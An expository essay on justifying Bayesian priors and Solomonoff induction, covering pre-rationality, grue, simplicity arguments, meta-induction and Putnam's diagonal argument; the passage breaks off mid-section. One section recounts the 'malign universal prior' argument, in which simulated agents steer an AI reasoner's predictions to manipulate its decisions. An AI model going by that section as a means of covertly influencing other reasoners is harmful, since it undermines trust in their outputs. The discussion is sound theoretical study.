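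Hanson thinks culture offers little help either. Children may copy different beliefs from the adults around them, but the usual theories don't imply that some children are much better at picking the true ones. If some children learn more from what they see, that should be modeled as a difference in information. He allows that relying on a tendency the whole species shares may not violate the condition, but such a tendency couldn't justify differences between people.

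One might object that Ann learned about genetics during her life, so her pre-agent couldn't have known about it. Hanson's answer is to add background information B to both sides:

q_A(E | the assignment of priors, and B) = p_A(E | B).

If B contains the laws of inheritance, the same argument applies to what Ann believes after learning them.

The argument is weaker against someone who thinks she could not have had another prior. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that she was certain to be an optimist and he was certain to be a pessimist. Then only the second row of the table is possible. Ann's q_A can give a good harvest a 60% chance and Bob's q_B can give it a 40% chance, and both meet the condition. They agree completely about how the genes were passed on but still have different priors. Hanson's claim that Bayesians who agree enough about origins must share a prior therefore requires them to agree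 on more than how priors were assigned. They must also agree about the event itself, or think that they could have had each other's priors.

### A robot that knows a coin chose its prior

The computer engineer Wei Dai tested the condition with a thought experiment in which a programmer flips a coin to choose a robot's prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (Demski 2018) discusses a version in which the robot believes that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the flip. Suppose the robot gets 2/3 and then learns that a coin flip chose its prior.

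The robot must build its pre-prior from only its present beliefs and the programmer's account. It believes that the programmer's coin has no influence on the next coin, and that the next coin has a 2/3 chance of heads and would have had the same chance if the programmer had chosen the other prior. This pre-prior meets Hanson's condition in the case that occurred. In the other case, the condition requires 1/3, but the robot still assigns 2/3. To meet the condition in both cases, the robot would have to believe that the two coins are correlated, which the programmer has told it is false.

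This doesn't violate the laws of probability. The robot can conclude that the other version of itself would have been wrong. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives a similar example, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's optimism by hitting keys on the number pad at random. The AI learns to predict most things accurately, but the setting still skews its view of whatever it doesn't know.

In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai says that a rational creator would have given us pre-rational priors, but that evolution isn't a rational process. Hanson replied that the condition has little to do with whether anyone had a rational creator, and that the point was to take into account the information in how one was created. Demski thinks both have a point. He interprets Hanson as wanting people to learn about the random influences on their priors, correct for them, and trust only what is left,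 though it is easy to misread the equation as saying that a reasoner must trust its origins. For example, an optimist who learned about the gene would move toward the species average.

The robot has no reason of its own to make such a correction, and Hanson's paper doesn't describe how to make it. Demski still finds the robot's position "intuitively quite problematic". He compares it to that of a robot whose memory is occasionally altered by cosmic rays. A programmer could design that robot to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of a hit, provided the damage isn't too great. This evidence corresponds to B. But the robot can make the repair only because its programmer gave it beliefs about cosmic rays in advance, and nobody gave the robot with the coin comparable beliefs.

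### Which prior to move to

The condition doesn't determine which prior the robot should adopt. If the robot decides that the programmer's coin is irrelevant, both possible priors must give heads the same probability, but this could be 1/2, 2/3 or any other number. *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* suggests a way to choose. The two possible robots can't communicate, since only one exists, but they are so alike that each can infer what the other would do. If one moved to 1/2, so would the other. No other value has this property, because the situation is symmetric only around 1/2. The method depends on that symmetry, so it wouldn't provide an answer if the coin had chosen between 90% and 40%, for example. Wei Dai wasn't sure that the robot would need to actually change its prior, since it might be enough to choose actions that suit both versions.

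Another possibility is to average the priors. In an example from the comments on Demski's post, everyone is born with a prior set by rolling a six-sided die. A roll of 1 gives a proposition a probability of 0.1, a roll of 2 gives 0.2, and so on up to 0.6, so the average is 0.35. The commenter thought that replacing one's own roll with the average was a "wasted motion", because neither number has anything to do with the truth.

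Demski answered that averaging lowers the expected squared error, the squared distance between the probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The expected error falls from 0.452 to 0.423 if the proposition is true, and from 0.152 to 0.123 if it is false. Demski says Yudkowsky rejects this argument because one could measure error differently, but Demski thinks most sensible measures would also favour the average. He adds that a proper Bayesian update would be better than averaging.

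However, these figures apply to someone who hasn't rolled yet. Suppose Ann rolled a 6 and believes the proposition with probability 0.6. By her own probabilities, her expected error is 0.24 if she keeps 0.6 and 0.3025 if she switches to 0.35. Averaging lowers expected error only by a pre-agent's probabilities, so Ann would have to accept the pre-agent's point of view before the calculation gave her a reason to switch.

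Demski's main doubt about the formalism is that an actual agent doesn't have a pre-prior in Hanson's sense or use one to make decisions. Someone else adds it, as an extrapolation, to state the pre-rationality condition, so it is unclear why the agent should care about it. But people do find Hanson's argument relevant to themselves. Demski wants a version that uses only the agent's own prior and explains which priors become pre-rational after learning an appropriate B.

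Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point. He said researchers can only collect constraints on rationality one at a time, and he meant to add one. Demski accepted this for a first proposal. He compared it to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, because John Nash didn't have to explain how players would get there. But game theorists later found that Nash equilibria are often hard to reach, and Demski takes this as a sign that the assumptions behind them are too demanding. He would likewise count it against pre-rationality if nobody could ever explain how to become pre-rational.

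### Whether the argument also applies to values

Wei Dai also objected that if we should treat our priors as something we learned about ourselves, it seems we should treat our utility functions the same way, since genes and upbringing shape both. Pre-rational people would then all have to want the same things, or at least have values that differ much less from person to person than people's values actually do. Wei Dai regarded this as a possible reductio ad absurdum of the condition.

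In the comments on *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person who has them. If you change and the world doesn't, your beliefs about the world should stay the same, but there is nothing wrong with your values changing.

Choices alone don't show where beliefs end and values begin. Only the product of probability and utility affects a decision, so someone who gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 10 acts the same as someone who gives it 0.4 and 15, provided their other probabilities and utilities offset each other in the same way. Hanson acknowledges this and separates the two by what they mean, treating whatever concerns the world as part of probability. Wei Dai agreed that preferences have an objective and a subjective part, but suspected that the line between them might not fall between the prior and the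 utility function.

### Examining a prior with the mind it produced

Demski contrasts Hanson's position with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. By Demski's account, Yudkowsky thinks that no argument could persuade every possible mind and that justification has to end somewhere. On this view, people therefore don't have to give up a prior just because a biased process produced it, since no prior could come from an infinite chain of unbiased steps.

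Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives origins a larger role than this summary suggests. He exempts no belief from examination. When he asks whether to trust his brain, he considers its causal history and finds reasons on both sides. Natural selection shaped the brain for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, but it would also have eliminated brains that were hopeless at reasoning. He denies that anyone can carry out this examination from a neutral position. He has to use the brain he is examining, so the justification eventually goes in a loop.

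He illustrates the role of the prior with an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If the urn's maker chose a fixed chance of red at random, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. A reasoner with the wrong prior could likewise conclude that each sunrise makes the next one less likely. If this reasoner predicts that the sun won't rise and it does, the reasoner becomes more confident in the same prediction for the next day.

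On this view, a suspicious origin is evidence, and each person has to judge its importance using the beliefs they already have. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, similarly argues that a belief's cause is sometimes logically relevant to whether we should accept it, although philosophers usually treat judging a belief by its cause as a fallacy. In the case of the singing fleas, you already believe that altering a brain at random is a bad way to learn about fleas, so by your own standards you should drop the belief. The robot's standards don't require it to drop its prior, so Yudkowsky's approach leaves the prior unchanged, while Hanson's condition counts it as irrational.

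Yudkowsky's appeal to natural selection also relies on the prior it supports. A record of survival counts in favour of a brain only for someone who already expects what worked before to work again, as with Ebtekar and colleagues' surviving creatures. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of circularity and says the alternative is to use something worse than one's best judgement.

### Applying the condition to a universal machine

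We can apply Hanson's condition to someone who defends a particular universal machine, though his paper doesn't discuss Solomonoff induction. Suppose Ann and Bob each use the universal prior of the machine they learned about as students. Hanson's model is finite, so we let the states be the possible sequences of the first thousand bits of data, plus one state for data that end early.

As before, a hypothesis that predicts every bit has a 10-bit codeword on Ann's machine and a 110-bit codeword on Bob's, and its only serious rival is a fair coin. The probability that the first thousand bits follow the hypothesis is about 2⁻¹⁰ for Ann and 2⁻¹¹⁰ for Bob. If Ann admits that she would have used Bob's machine had she gone to his university, the condition requires her to believe that the data are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to follow the hypothesis if she went to her own university as if she went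 to his. If she thinks her education has nothing to do with the data, she violates the condition.

Ann could reply that she would have chosen her machine wherever she had studied, because there is a good argument for it. This meets the condition, but Bob can say the same about his machine, so Ann would have to give the argument. Familiarity or convenience wouldn't be enough, since she would have found a different machine familiar at Bob's university.

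She could also average the two machines' priors with equal weights. On any data, the average loses at most one bit more than the better of the two, so in this example Ann gives up very little and Bob may gain about 99 bits. But the average, like Young's larger averages, is the universal prior of some machine, so she still has to defend a particular machine.

Averaging is less attractive when the other machine is G, which favours grue. After ten green emeralds, its prediction for the eleventh and an ordinary machine's cancel out. Someone who gave the two machines equal weight because she thought only chance had kept her from using G would therefore consider green and blue equally likely. Ann can say that no ordinary education would have given her such a machine, but she learned how people acquire their priors by generalising from what she has seen, and the machine she is defending determines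 how she generalises.

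## Arguments from indifference and simplicity

Ann needs an argument for her machine that would still have persuaded her if she had been at Bob's university. Some arguments start from ignorance. The reasoning is that if she has no idea which program produces the data, she should treat all programs alike, which makes short programs the most probable. Other arguments start from simplicity, and are meant to show that a reasoner can't avoid preferring simple hypotheses or that preferring them leads to the truth.

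### A world computed by a random program

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents the argument from ignorance in roughly this form:

1. Some program, running on a universal machine, produces the history of our world.
2. We don't know which program it is, so we should regard all infinite sequences of code bits as equally likely.
3. Therefore, we should expect a world with a short description, because random code is more likely to begin with a given short program than with a given long one.

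Since each extra bit halves a program's probability, a 5-bit program is 1,024 times as probable as a 15-bit one.

Lang contrasts this with treating all histories as equally likely, which makes learning impossible, as does Ebtekar and colleagues' uniform prior over functions. He thinks that moving the randomness from the history to the code explains why we can predict the world at all, and that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

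He adds that the predictions would converge to the truth even if someone had picked the program to make prediction hard. But they converge for every universal machine, so convergence gives Ann no reason to prefer hers.

### What to treat alike

Indifference gives different results depending on which things are treated alike. Neth (2026) shows this in *Gruesome predictions* with two emeralds, each either green or blue. He calls an emerald "grue" if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second, and "bleen" otherwise.

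| What is equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give the first emerald an equal chance of being green or blue, and each seems a reasonable way to express ignorance. But seeing a green emerald leaves the probability that the next one is green unchanged under the first prior, raises it under the second and lowers it under the third.

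Neth considers whether we could exclude the third prior by also requiring that the order of the colours not affect the probability of a sequence. With three emeralds, the prior based on grue violates this condition, because it gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12. But people who think in terms of grue could require instead that the order of grue and bleen not matter, which would exclude the ordinary prior. Neth does find a reason to prefer green that doesn't depend on anyone's language. If we pick emeralds at random and their colours don't depend on when we look, then GB and BG should be equally likely. However, this is an assumption about emeralds and how we sample them, so someone who knows nothing can't use it. Ignoring the order of the colours also prevents a reasoner from ever learning the pattern GBGBGB….

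The same choice arises with programs. Lang's argument treats all infinite sequences of code alike. If we instead treated all programs up to some maximum length alike, the 5-bit program would be no more probable than the 15-bit one. In the comments on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, one person thinks that Solomonoff induction gives every hypothesis equal weight and that simple ones win because they have more copies. Another replies that infinitely many programs can't have equal weights. Both are right, because the measure is uniform over infinite inputs but uneven over the programs those inputs begin with.

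The grouping depends on the machine, and some machines turn random code into random histories. Suppose a new machine, built from an ordinary universal machine U, first reads 100 bits. If they are all zeros, it runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it copies the rest of the input to the output. The new machine is still universal, but given random code, it almost always outputs random bits. After 50 zeros in a row, its probability of another zero exceeds 1/2 by less than one part in a quadrillion. For many predictions, treating all of this machine's inputs alike is therefore almost the same as treating all histories alike. Lang's premises don't exclude such a machine unless we add a premise about which machine runs the world.

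Sterkenburg raises a further problem in his 2026 chapter. By the representation theorem, biased coin flips fed to suitable machines yield the same universal priors as fair ones. The fair coin therefore appears in some descriptions of a universal prior, while other descriptions of the same prior contain no equal treatment. Arguing that one fair description is enough would justify every universal prior, including that of the machine that favours grue, because each has such a description.

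Lang considers the random program a useful model but doubts that it literally describes the world. The dependence on a machine seems unnatural to him, and he isn't sure that the universe is discrete or computed. He also suspects that when we have only a few observations, we should trust our evolved priors over the universal prior, because they may suit our universe better.

### Agents inside short programs

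Lang's argument makes short programs probable, but it doesn't follow that their output will continue in an orderly way. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because some short programs contain agents who choose what the program prints. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, develops the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

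1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in them.
2. These beings may realise that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe contributes to it.
3. They can look for such reasoners, pick one, and make their universe print what that reasoner is going to observe.
4. The reasoner then gives their program a lot of weight, and the beings can influence a decision by changing what it prints next.

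The beings' program may have more weight than a correct one because it can describe the observer in fewer bits. Lang points out that a hypothesis about our observations has to describe our place in the universe as well as the universe. As a made-up example, suppose the laws take 500 bits and our place takes 300, for a total of 800. The beings' universe might have simpler laws that take 400 bits, and another 50 bits might specify where in that universe to read the output. If the beings pick this particular reasoner with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, their contribution has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁵⁰, which is 2²⁵⁰ times that of the correct program.

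The regret bound still holds. If the correct program has an 800-bit codeword, the beings can make the reasoner give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 800 times. But a single error could be enough if it affects an important decision. As with the grue machine, two hypotheses agree about the past and differ about the next observation, but here nobody has to rig the machine because an ordinary short program causes the problem.

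#### Whether the agents could do it

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the beings could carry out such a plan. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. At best, they can study a reasoner who uses a computable approximation.

The beings can influence that reasoner only if the approximation runs their universe as one of its programs. A simulation of the reasoner would therefore contain a simulation of the beings, along with other programs and many irrelevant galaxies. The simulated beings would run much more slowly than the real ones. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the reasoner reads their output, that moment would be in the real beings' distant past, too late to change. They might get around this by predicting events without simulating them. For instance,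 they could guess that the reasoner will reuse an output channel it has used once. But to decide what to print, they would have to forecast the distant future of another universe.

Speed is also a problem for these beings. The universal prior weights programs by length, regardless of how long they run, but a reasoner who needs answers soon will prefer fast programs, and simulating a universe to obtain a few bits is slow. The practical methods that the beings can analyse give them little weight. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't analyse it well.

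A commenter replies that influencing a process usually takes much less computation than running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without creating a copy of the government and ten copies of the experts. The commenter also thinks it reasonable to assume, as an idealisation, that the beings have found a good approximation. Computer scientists, for example, learn a lot from worst-case running times and know roughly when these are misleading. Good methods of prediction don't all favour speed, either, since some theories in physics take a very long time to calculate with.

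The critic answers that some idealisations fail however small the neglected effect is. For example, a theory that leaves out the extremely thin layer of slowed air next to an aircraft's wing gets the interaction between the wing and the air badly wrong. Here the neglected effect is the error in the beings' approximation. The reasoner they approximate runs programs containing beings who are also approximating, perhaps more crudely, so the errors may not stay small.

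The critic has a good case that nobody has explained how the beings would get the necessary information, but this doesn't show that they couldn't get it. That isn't enough for the argument from a random program, which has to rule out the possibility that short programs are probable but untrustworthy. We can't tell from a program's length whether it is trustworthy.

### Why the weights have to fall

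A more modest argument assumes only that some program, not necessarily a random one, produces our observations, and that we don't want to rule any program out in advance. Then every program needs a positive weight. The weights must add up to no more than 1, so sufficiently long programs must all have very small weights.

The proof relies on the weights summing to at most 1. At most 1,000 programs can therefore have a weight of 1/1000 or more, and every program longer than the longest of these has a weight below 1/1000. The same reasoning works for any other positive number, so for any program with a positive weight, only finitely many others can have as much weight or more.

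This is a kind of Occam's razor that nobody with real-valued weights can avoid. But the weights could rise with length up to a million bits, or any other finite length, before they start to fall. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* points out that we can also take infinitely many pairs of programs and swap the weights within each pair. For example, we could pair every program of the form "ten zeros, then ones" with a simpler program, so that the grue hypotheses get the larger weights. The total stays the same, so the proof still applies.

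The proof also works for any ordering of the programs, not just by length. If we assigned them serial numbers by drawing lots, the weights would still have to approach zero as the serial numbers grew, but a low serial number wouldn't be a sign of truth. The argument shows that some hypotheses must get more weight than others, for the same reason that de Finetti's lottery can't be fair, but it doesn't show that the short ones should.

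Another commenter asks us to suppose we learned that the universe can hold only a limited amount of information, so that only finitely many programs could be running it. We could then use a uniform prior over those programs, or one that favours the longest, and Solomonoff's method of prediction would work with either. The commenter concludes that it would be absurd for the justification of Occam's razor to depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scale, since this makes no difference to everyday reasoning. A third participant accepts the consequence and thinks the razor doesn't apply if all we know leaves only finitely many possibilities.

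The claim that any prior would work in the finite case is true only in the long run. A uniform prior over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs gives each a regret bound of 1,000 bits, whereas a prior based on length may give a short program a bound of 10 bits. Favouring short programs prevents many errors if the true program is short, but adds errors if it is long. To choose between the two priors, we would already have to know whether the world is likely to be simple, which the summability argument was supposed to help establish.

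### A learner who only looks at fit

Data alone cannot replace a ranking of hypotheses, because different hypotheses can fit the same data equally well. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. The obvious rule doubles each number and gives 16 next, but a fourth-degree polynomial gives the same four numbers and then 7. Both fit perfectly, so someone who prefers 16 must be using something other than fit.

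In their basic model, a learner predicts one bit in each period. She earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and she wants the highest long-run average. She chooses a theory each time, and a theory gives a prediction after every possible history. The model makes three assumptions about the theories:

- They are deterministic, and one of them generates the data.
- There are only countably many, so that one can number them.
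- Whatever finite sequence of bits appears, at least one theory fits it.

Suppose the learner judges theories only by how well they fit the data. After any history, some unrefuted theories predict 0 and others predict 1, and she has no reason to prefer either group. Gilboa and Samuelson assume that she then picks from each group with probability 1/2. In the long run she therefore predicts correctly half the time, no better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. She may choose the true theory by luck, but she soon leaves it for another that fits equally well.

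Now suppose she ranks the theories in advance and always uses the highest-ranked one that still fits. If the true theory ranks thousandth and there are no ties, every error refutes one of the 999 theories ranked above the true one, so she makes at most 999 errors and her long-run average is 1.

The ranking must place only finitely many theories at or above any given theory. Gilboa and Samuelson illustrate what can go wrong otherwise. If all the theories that start with a 0 tie for first place and the data start with a 0, she is back to choosing at random. If she compares theories at the first place where they differ and ranks the one that predicts a 1 higher, there are no ties, but infinitely many theories rank above "zeros forever". When the data are all zeros, she predicts a 1 every time and earns nothing.

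They also test whether it is enough to keep a theory until the data refute it. In their example, the learner picks at random among theories that predict some number of zeros, then a single 1, then zeros again. The data are all zeros. She keeps each theory until its 1 fails to appear, then picks another of the same kind, and her average is still 1/2. Keeping a theory until it is refuted does work if she picks each new theory from the unrefuted ones with probability proportional to its fixed positive weight. But these weights can't all be equal, so they rank some theories above others and amount to a pre-prior.

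In a noisy world, fit is an even worse guide. Suppose random errors make the true theory wrong 10% of the time. Some theory still fits any finite history perfectly, so a learner who insists on the best fit will drop the true theory and keep switching. Accepting every theory that has been right at least 85% of the time doesn't help if she chooses among them without a ranking, since her average is then 1/2 again. Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that she has to accept a somewhat worse fit to get a higher-ranked theory, and should adopt a theory only after it has fitted well for long enough.

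This is a good argument against doing without a pre-prior, but it barely helps in choosing one. A learner using any ranking that meets the condition eventually earns the maximum. Moving the true theory from thousandth place to place 10³⁰ adds only a finite number of errors, which doesn't affect a long-run average. A learner can rank a million grue theories above "all emeralds are green" and still succeed. Gilboa and Samuelson note that two acceptable rankings can't differ too wildly, since a theory far enough down one must also be far down the other. But there is no limit on how far down "far enough" can be, as in the summability argument.

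A Bayesian who gives every theory a positive prior automatically has an acceptable ranking, with the most probable theory first. Many different priors produce the same ranking, and they are equivalent in the model.

They call a criterion objective if it depends only on the probabilities that theories gave to past observations, and subjective if it doesn't depend on the data. A single correct ranking that every rational person had to accept would therefore still count as subjective. The theorem leaves open whether there is such a ranking, so it doesn't show that the ranking must be a matter of taste, although their title may suggest that it does.

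### Occam's razor from reliability

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines an argument that the ranking should be by simplicity. He separates two versions of the razor. As practical advice, it is easy to accept, since simple theories are easier to use. The controversial version promises that preferring simple hypotheses will generally lead us to the truth. Sterkenburg finds the following argument for it suggested in many writings on Solomonoff's theory:

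1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable.
3. Therefore, predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable.

"Distinctive" means that other predictors don't have this bias toward simplicity. The conclusion wouldn't follow without that word, because other predictors with the same bias could fail. The first premise rests on the definition of the universal prior, and the second on the convergence theorem.

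Sterkenburg uses the representation theorem to restate the argument. The predictors that supposedly prefer simplicity are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give some weight to every semicomputable hypothesis. In Bayesian terms, anyone who uses such a mixture assumes that one of those hypotheses describes the source of the data, which Sterkenburg calls the assumption of effectiveness. Any Bayesian mixture is reliable if the true source is among its hypotheses, so the argument shows only that predictors which assume effectiveness are reliable if that assumption is true.

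Ann's mixture over her first hypothesis class, a fair coin and a two-headed coin, is reliable whenever the coin is one of those two. This reliability doesn't justify favoring two-headed coins in general, or expecting coins to be of these two kinds.

We can check Sterkenburg's diagnosis by making hypotheses with long codewords more probable than those with short ones, up to a length of a million bits. Every hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so the predictor is still reliable in the sense of the second premise. Reliability therefore can't come from the preference for short codewords. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg attributes it to dominance alone and says it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. A preference for simplicity could still make learning faster if the truth is simple, but the argument was supposed to give us a reason to expect a simple truth.

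He also questions whether the preference is really for simplicity. Any probability distribution can serve as a code in which a string of probability p has a description of about −log₂ p bits. If a predictor gives 99% probability to the next emerald being blue and 1% to green, "blue" takes about 0.01 bits in its code and "green" about 6.6. Every predictor therefore favors what is simple in its own code, including predictors we would call perverse. Proponents reply with the invariance theorem, but its constant depends on the machines, and the choice of machine is what Ann was trying to justify. In his 2018 thesis, Sterkenburg concludes that the notion of simplicity as compressibility is problematic.

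He doesn't apply his criticism of simplicity arguments to the minimum description length principle, a statistical method that Solomonoff's theory partly inspired. The principle measures the complexity of whole classes of hypotheses, and effectiveness is not fundamental to it.

### Neural networks that favour simple functions

One could defend the universal prior with empirical evidence rather than a proof. Neural networks predict many kinds of real data well. If they do so because they favour simple functions, then a preference for simplicity seems to work in our world, and perhaps the universal prior is the ideal version of that preference.

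*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025), which Sterkenburg discusses at the end of his chapter, provides evidence about the networks. Mingard and colleagues studied Boolean functions, which turn a row of input bits into a single output bit. With three input bits there are eight possible rows, so a function is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. A uniform prior would give each a probability of 1/256. Mingard and colleagues randomly set the parameters of a fully connected network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and checked which function the network computed. The probability that random parameters produce a function f is the network's prior P(f) before any training.

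This prior was far from uniform. The probability of a function roughly followed

P(f) ≈ 2^−K̃(f),

where K̃ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method that saves space by referring back to earlier repetitions. By this formula, a function whose description is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. The result didn't depend much on how they sampled the parameters, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. They suggest that if this bias matches the simplicity of real data, it would help explain why trained networks do well on new examples. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, because in both cases every hypothesis is possible in principle and simpler ones are exponentially more probable.

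Lang describes the same analogy. A universal machine turns random bits into a history, much as a network turns random parameters into a function. He thinks the analogy could be close if training also resembles Bayesian updating. The design of the network would then play the role of the universal machine, so the experiment doesn't remove the need to choose one.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but he thinks Mingard and colleagues have identified one particular bias, not a universal one. Lempel-Ziv compression can't find every pattern a program can. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but they don't contain the kind of repetition that Lempel-Ziv exploits. A prior based on Lempel-Ziv compression would treat a long run of those digits much like coin flips, while a universal prior would eventually predict them.

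Sterkenburg argues that saying the network approximates the universal prior doesn't explain its success, because every computable method approximates some universal prior. For any such method, we can design a universal machine that runs only a program for that method within a given limit on computation. Even a network that made terrible predictions would therefore count as an approximation.

A reasoner who takes the success of the networks as a reason to favour machines on which short programs correspond to functions like these has to avoid counting that success twice. Suppose Ann gives a two-headed coin and a fair one equal odds and then sees ten heads. The odds are now 1,024 to 1 for the two-headed coin. If she decides that those odds would have made a better prior and updates them on the same ten heads, she gets 1,048,576 to 1. Likewise, someone who picks a programming language because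 it makes the known laws of physics short can't then cite the shortness of those laws as further evidence for them.

If she counts the evidence only once, she is updating an earlier prior, and that prior determines whether past success makes future success more likely. Ebtekar and colleagues made the same point about experience in general. Sterkenburg recommends asking, for each learning method, including deep neural networks, which kinds of data suit its bias and which don't.

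## Arguments from optimality, and the limits computability sets

The arguments from simplicity all justify a prior by assuming something about the world. A universal prior can be defended without such assumptions by comparing it with other prediction methods instead of with the truth. By the regret bound, a mixture that gives a method a weight of 1/1024 loses at most 10 bits more than that method, whatever the data.

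This guarantees only that the reasoner would have gained little by using another method from the pool of methods that the mixture combines. The predictions may still be poor. If the data are a million coin tosses, even the best method will lose about a million bits, and so will the mixture.

Sterkenburg calls a method universally reliable if it predicts well whatever process generates the data, and universally optimal if it predicts nearly as well as any other method whatever the data are. The reliability of a universal prior depends on the data coming from a computable process, and natural processes may not be computable. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, isn't hampered by the computability restrictions that statisticians face. But if every usable method is computable, a mixture of all computable predictors seems to be optimal among usable methods without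 any assumption about nature.

### Reichenbach and Schurz

Sterkenburg compares this defence to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's "vindication" of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, so he tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. His "straight rule" takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. The rule will find the limit of the frequency if there is one, and no method could find a limit otherwise.

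Many other rules share this property, so Reichenbach's argument supports them as strongly as it supports the straight rule. Suppose 7,000 of the first 10,000 bits are ones. The straight rule gives 70%. A rule that adds 1,000/n to the observed frequency after n bits gives 80%, but the added term shrinks to zero as n grows, so this rule finds every limit that the straight rule finds.

Gerhard Schurz calls his more sophisticated version meta-induction. A meta-inductivist applies induction to methods of prediction, giving more weight to those that have done well. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) describes two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction is predictively optimal. The second argues from experience that ordinary induction has a better record than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist has reason to use it. This is meant to avoid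 David Hume's charge of circularity, because the first step gives a reason to trust track records that doesn't itself rely on past success.

A finite pool also avoids the lottery problem. With 1,024 methods, the meta-inductivist can give each a weight of 1/1024, which limits her regret relative to the best of them to at most 10 bits. If a fortune-teller in the pool predicted better than the scientists, the meta-inductivist would soon follow the fortune-teller.

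Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the meta-inductive argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction. But he thinks it justifies only sticking with induction for now, since the track records could change. Schurz (2024) responds with a method meant to justify generalisations as well. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

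The second step does not solve the grue problem. After ten green emeralds, a method that predicts green and a grue method that predicts a change to blue have identical records. To favour green, the meta-inductivist has to start with unequal weights or leave the grue method out of the pool.

Sterkenburg also argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality for a pool that grows as people invent new methods. Equal weights are again a problem, because each new method needs some weight and the number of methods may have no limit. A mixture of all computable predictors would include every future method from the start, but Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that nobody could use it.

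### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of Carnap's inductive logic. He thought that an adequate method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise it would hardly be a method. He proved that no method meets both conditions. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which builds a sequence to defeat any computable predictor:

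1. Calculate the predictor's forecast for the next bit.
2. Write down whichever bit it considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie.
3. Repeat, using everything written so far as the data.

For example, Laplace's rule predicts a 1 with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits with n₁ ones. At each step we write the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It falls to 1/3, so we write 1. It returns to 1/2, so we write 0, and then it falls to 2/5, so we write 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

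We could repair the rule by mixing it in equal parts with the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 0. The repaired predictor gives a probability of 3/4 that the first bit is 0, so the procedure starts with a 1. This refutes the new hypothesis, and the procedure goes on to produce 10010101…. If we added this sequence to the mixture too, the procedure would produce a different one.

The procedure works for any computable predictor, and the sequence it produces is computable because the steps above are a program for it. A second predictor that runs this program has no loss at all, while the first loses at least one bit every time. After a million bits, its regret is at least a million bits. (If we can only approximate the forecasts, we write a bit whose probability is certainly below 51%, and the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits each time.)

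A mixture of all computable predictors is optimal in the sense that it has limited regret relative to each of them. That same property means it can't be computable, so it isn't a usable method itself. We could make the mixture computable by including only some predictors, for instance those that run within a fixed time limit. Logical inductors are similarly limited to competing with polynomial-time traders. But some slower computable method would perfectly predict the smaller mixture's own diagonal sequence.

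### Why Levin's approach doesn't escape it

Levin's semimeasures seem to avoid this problem. The diagonal construction fails for machines that may stall, and each universal prior belongs to the class of semicomputable semimeasures and dominates every member of it. If we count all semicomputable methods as possible, a universal prior seems to be a possible method that does nearly as well as every other.

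Semicomputability applies to the probabilities of whole strings, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities. The approximations to both probabilities can only rise as computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the current approximations are 0.2 for x1 and 0.5 for x, so the forecast of a 1 after x is 40%. If further computation raises the approximation for x to 0.8 and leaves the one for x1 unchanged, the forecast falls to 25%.

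Leike and Hutter first proved that the forecasts of a universal prior aren't semicomputable. Sterkenburg found a simpler proof:

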